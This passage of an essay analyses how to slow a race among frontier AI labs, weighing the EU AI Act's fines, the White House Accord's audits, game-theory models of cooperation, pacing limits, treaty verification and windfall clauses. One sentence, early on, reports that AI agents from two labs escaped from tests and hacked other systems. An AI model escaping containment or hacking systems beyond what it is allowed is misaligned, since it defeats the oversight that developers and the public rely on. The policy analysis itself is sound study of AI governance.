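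Only the European Commission can punish a company. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. If Gan's estimate is right, a company worth $1.5 trillion that delays while its rivals continue loses that much in a day and a half. Losing European customers would cost a company far more than the fine, so the power to restrict sales is probably the stronger deterrent.

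The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act is weakest inside the labs before release, which is where a race to automate AI research would mostly take place.

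### Would the White House Accord slow the race?

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers in the White House Accord: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of these practices. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and the companies need not publish what the auditors find.

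Gan applied his race model to the Accord and found that audits could lower the risk of catastrophe, but that each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the lower danger would lead each lab to race harder, so capability research would rise from 50% to 61% of compute and the risk would fall only to 66%. In Gan's other cases with more productive safety research, faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

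Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would not work either, since each lab would gain by breaking it. Still, cutting the risk of catastrophe by nine percentage points would be a large benefit from a short document. Gan's model cannot predict whether the audits will be any good.

The best defence of voluntary agreements is that they are quick. The six companies signed within months of that summer's hacking incidents, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2026. Voluntary steps can also become law. Two years after Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, California required large developers to publish their own. The Accord's text mentions turning its measures into laws or regulations.

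A voluntary agreement can also become a reason not to legislate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump said AI firms should police themselves. California made the framework compulsory but not the promise to pause that the first framework had contained, so the hardest part of a voluntary policy may be the least likely to become law.

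### What makes cooperation stable?

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: it trusts its rivals to cooperate, gains more when everyone does, loses less if it alone is careful, gains less by exploiting a careful rival, and loses more when everyone cuts corners.

The earlier two-lab game shows how these work. Once courts had reduced the reward for exploiting a careful rival to 2, a lab did best by being careful if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. Any one of the following changes lowers that threshold to 33%.

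| Change to the game | Old value | New value | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs gain more from being careful | 3 | 4 | Customers or governments that buy only from careful labs |
| A lab loses less by being careful alone | 0 | 0.5 | A promise that lapses as soon as a rival breaks it |
| A lab gains less by exploiting a careful rival | 2 | 1 | Liability, or a smaller prize for winning |
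| Both labs lose more by cutting safety | 1 | 0.5 | Better evidence that racing is dangerous |

Verification doesn't change these payoffs, but it can raise a lab's trust that its rival will be careful. For example, a lab might think its rival is only 40% likely to be careful, which is too low for it to be careful itself. It could become careful if inspections raised that estimate to 60%, or if one of the changes above lowered the trust it needs to 33%.

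### Fear of falling behind

A conditional commitment limits what a lab loses if its rivals cheat, because the lab can then stop holding back. That also gives the rivals a reason to comply. Such a commitment works badly if one careless company can release everyone else from it. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of the world's use of them had joined. Members then restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join less profitable. An AI agreement could similarly restrict outsiders' access to chips or large markets.

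Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One measure of capability would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A lab could therefore stay within the limit on loss while using reinforcement learning to make its model more capable.

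A common rule addresses the fear of falling behind more directly, because nobody falls behind by following a rule that everyone else follows. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

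The right rule is much less clear. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so opponents attack plans that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would bring. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support for legal reasons. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A law that set the limit would avoid most of this problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

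A common limit on speed also tends to keep the leaders ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. According to Fudenberg and Koh, other critics warn that government limits could mainly protect established firms' profits. A lab in third place may resent such a rule, as Japanese officers resented the 5:3 ratio, even if it worries about the danger as much as the leader does. Letting smaller labs catch up before the limit applies to them would make the rule fairer, but it would also bring more labs to the frontier.

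### Should one country go first?

A national rule leaves foreign competitors free to continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States could still begin slowing down alone, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

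In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a leading country can pause before a follower catches up. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer of these discoveries left to learn from as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

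The type of rule also matters. Gan finds that some rules make the leading country safer but the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing. One is a required lag before labs use new models for research, which resembles the waiting period Amodei wants. The lag slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous time.

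### Mistrust

Amodei's first step towards pacing is to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a lab is keeping its commitments. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a critical report but can't stop a training run.

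Competition also limits what invited evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But a rival deciding whether to slow down has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see all the evidence and tell the rival only whether Anthropic had complied.

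Verification between countries is harder, since no higher authority can punish a country that cheats. In one detailed plan from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters.

Gan examines whether such a pause could last. In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, but only 1 if the rival finds out in time and starts racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

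The pause gets harder to police over time because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme could advance faster each year. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors must then find cheating sooner, which requires more monitoring. At the start, enough monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains from the pause. After two years it would lower the payoff by 1.80, and both countries would do better to end the pause.

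| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't begin |

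None of these comes close to five years. A limit on the growth of compute might help most, because in the model the time to respond shrinks only while the stock of chips grows. Such a limit would make an AI treaty more like the battleship limits, which no country could quickly break in secret.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates in the table show which changes matter most, not how long a real treaty would last. He also leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which could be a bigger obstacle than the inspectors' salaries. On the other hand, the example assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. Gan calculates that a follower who cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but that the leader would then restart and still reach the most advanced stage first. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to fear cheating.

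### The size of the prize

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The clause would shrink the reward for winning the race, which inspections and common rules leave unchanged. Because enormous profits are unlikely for any one company, the promise costs little when the company makes it. Under one illustrative schedule, the company would keep all profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, then give away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

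Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year and one AI company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion. Under a clause designed to share the gains, the company would owe about $250 billion. That would pay for a great deal of public good, but the company would keep almost 90% of its profit and would still badly want to win. Gan finds that cutting the prize by two thirds lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A clause designed to slow the race would therefore have to take much more of the profit, and even then the winner would have power and fame.

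Companies also have trouble keeping such promises when they need money. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps in 2025, after saying that investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the amount of funding it now needed. A shortage of money helped to undo a promise meant to limit the rewards of winning the race, so a windfall clause should probably be made hard to amend before a company seeks billions more in funding.

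If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But labs would be tempted to publish late or keep their best ideas private. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals and to anyone who wanted to misuse them, and Gan's model leaves out both of these risks.

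### Too little compute for safety

Reserving compute or money for safety is the natural answer to a tight budget, and it may also help labs cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research lets firms hold back together under a wider range of conditions. Suppose that, in the earlier example, safety research advanced three quarters as fast as a racing firm instead of half as fast. Firms would then have to give up less speed to stay safe, so the lowest monthly risk at which restraint is possible would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%.

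This is more hopeful than Gan's finding that labs respond to better safety research by racing harder. The difference is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and react, while labs in Gan's model each choose one speed and stick to it. Reserved compute may therefore help most alongside an agreement on speed.

A reserve can also fail because nobody can check it, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge. A better promise would name an amount for each year and let an outsider inspect the accounts. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor, among other things, how it divides its compute, which would be a start if other labs did the same.

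### Does talk of a race create one?

Some of the pressure might come from the belief that there is a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that politicians who describe AI as a race make caution look like weakness and rivals look like enemies, which makes a real race more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, although American companies and officials often spoke as if it were.

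The two-lab game shows how this could happen. Suppose each lab will be careful only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will be too. If each is 60% sure, both are careful. If a series of alarming speeches lowers their confidence to 40%, both cut safety, and each then sees the other doing what the speakers predicted. But rhetoric can start a race only where trust would otherwise have prevented one. In the original game, where exploiting a careful rival was worth 5, both labs cut safety however much they trust each other.

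The rivalry is real, whatever people call it. American labs compete for the same customers and staff, and a lab that stopped would lose some of both. DeepSeek's founder has said the lab's goal is general AI, and the US government restricts chip exports because it sees China as a competitor. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, argues that if careful companies refused to build powerful AI, authoritarian governments might get it instead.

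Both sides can be right, because "race" covers several claims. It is well established that the companies are competing. It is much less certain that China's leaders would refuse a joint limit, or that the first to build superintelligence would win everything. Politicians should have to show evidence for these last two claims, which do the most to make restraint look pointless.

Only some kinds of better information would help, because knowing exactly how close a race is can make it riskier. It is more important for rivals to know whether the others are keeping their promises than who is ahead. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have just published could help rivals judge both.
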